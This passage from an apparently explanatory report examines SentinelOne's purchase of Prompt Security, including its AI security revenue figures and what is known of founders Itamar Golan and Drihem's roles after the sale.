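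There is little independent evidence of how well it works. Alspach (2026), in *SentinelOne's AI Security Surge Driving 'Separation' From The Pack*, quotes strong praise from executives at companies that sell SentinelOne's products and benefit from its success. One of them, Tristan Tarpinian of GuidePoint Security, said customers wanted fewer tools, which supports Golan's decision to join a larger platform. But another, Ryan O'Connell of Optiv, said "everybody's overselling their capabilities", referring to the market in general.

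In Calcalist's *SentinelOne's $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*, Weingarten called Prompt Security SentinelOne's fastest-growing platform offering and named Bell Canada as a customer. He also said that annual recurring revenue from AI security had tripled in the year to July 2026. That total includes Purple AI, the company's assistant for security analysts, so we can't tell from it how much Prompt Security earned.

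The growth was measured from July 2025, before SentinelOne owned Prompt Security. Unless SentinelOne added Prompt Security's revenue to the earlier figure, some of the growth came from the purchase. Weingarten expected AI security to pass $100 million in recurring revenue eventually, which implies it was still below that. SentinelOne's total recurring revenue was $1.16 billion in April 2026, so AI security probably made up less than a tenth of it.

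### Golan and Drihem since the sale

Golan signed his August 2025 post as co-founder and chief executive of Prompt Security. When VentureBeat asked him in November about his role and focus at SentinelOne, he described the product's direction but didn't give his job title. He said the aim was to bring runtime protection for AI into the same system that already secured devices, identities and cloud software. VentureBeat also asked what had become easier and harder since the sale, and in his published answer he mentioned only the wider reach.

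His SC Media biography, still online in May 2026, calls him chief executive and co-founder of "Prompt Security (a SentinelOne company)". It must date from after the sale was announced, but it is undated, and publications often leave such pages unchanged for years. It also says he hosts PromptCast, a podcast on AI and security. Prompt Security's website still listed the podcast in August 2026, though that doesn't show whether Golan was still recording it.

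There is even less evidence about Drihem. Calcalist named him as Prompt Security's chief technology officer in its report of the agreement, but no later source shows what he did after the sale closed.

There is no known announcement that either founder has left SentinelOne or taken a new post there. Golan most likely stayed to run Prompt Security at least through late 2025, and Drihem probably stayed at first as well. Their positions in December 2026 are unknown.

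Golan and Drihem may have had a financial reason to stay. At the end of January 2026, SentinelOne expected to spread the remaining cost of its restricted shares over another 1.26 years on average, or until about May 2027. The shares come from several acquisitions, and the annual report doesn't name the holders. If the two founders received some of them on the usual terms, they could lose part of what they earned from the sale by leaving early.

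In May 2026 SentinelOne announced that it would cut 8% of its workforce. It said the plan would concentrate investment on areas including AI, so Prompt Security's team may have had smaller cuts than others, but the company gave no breakdown by team.
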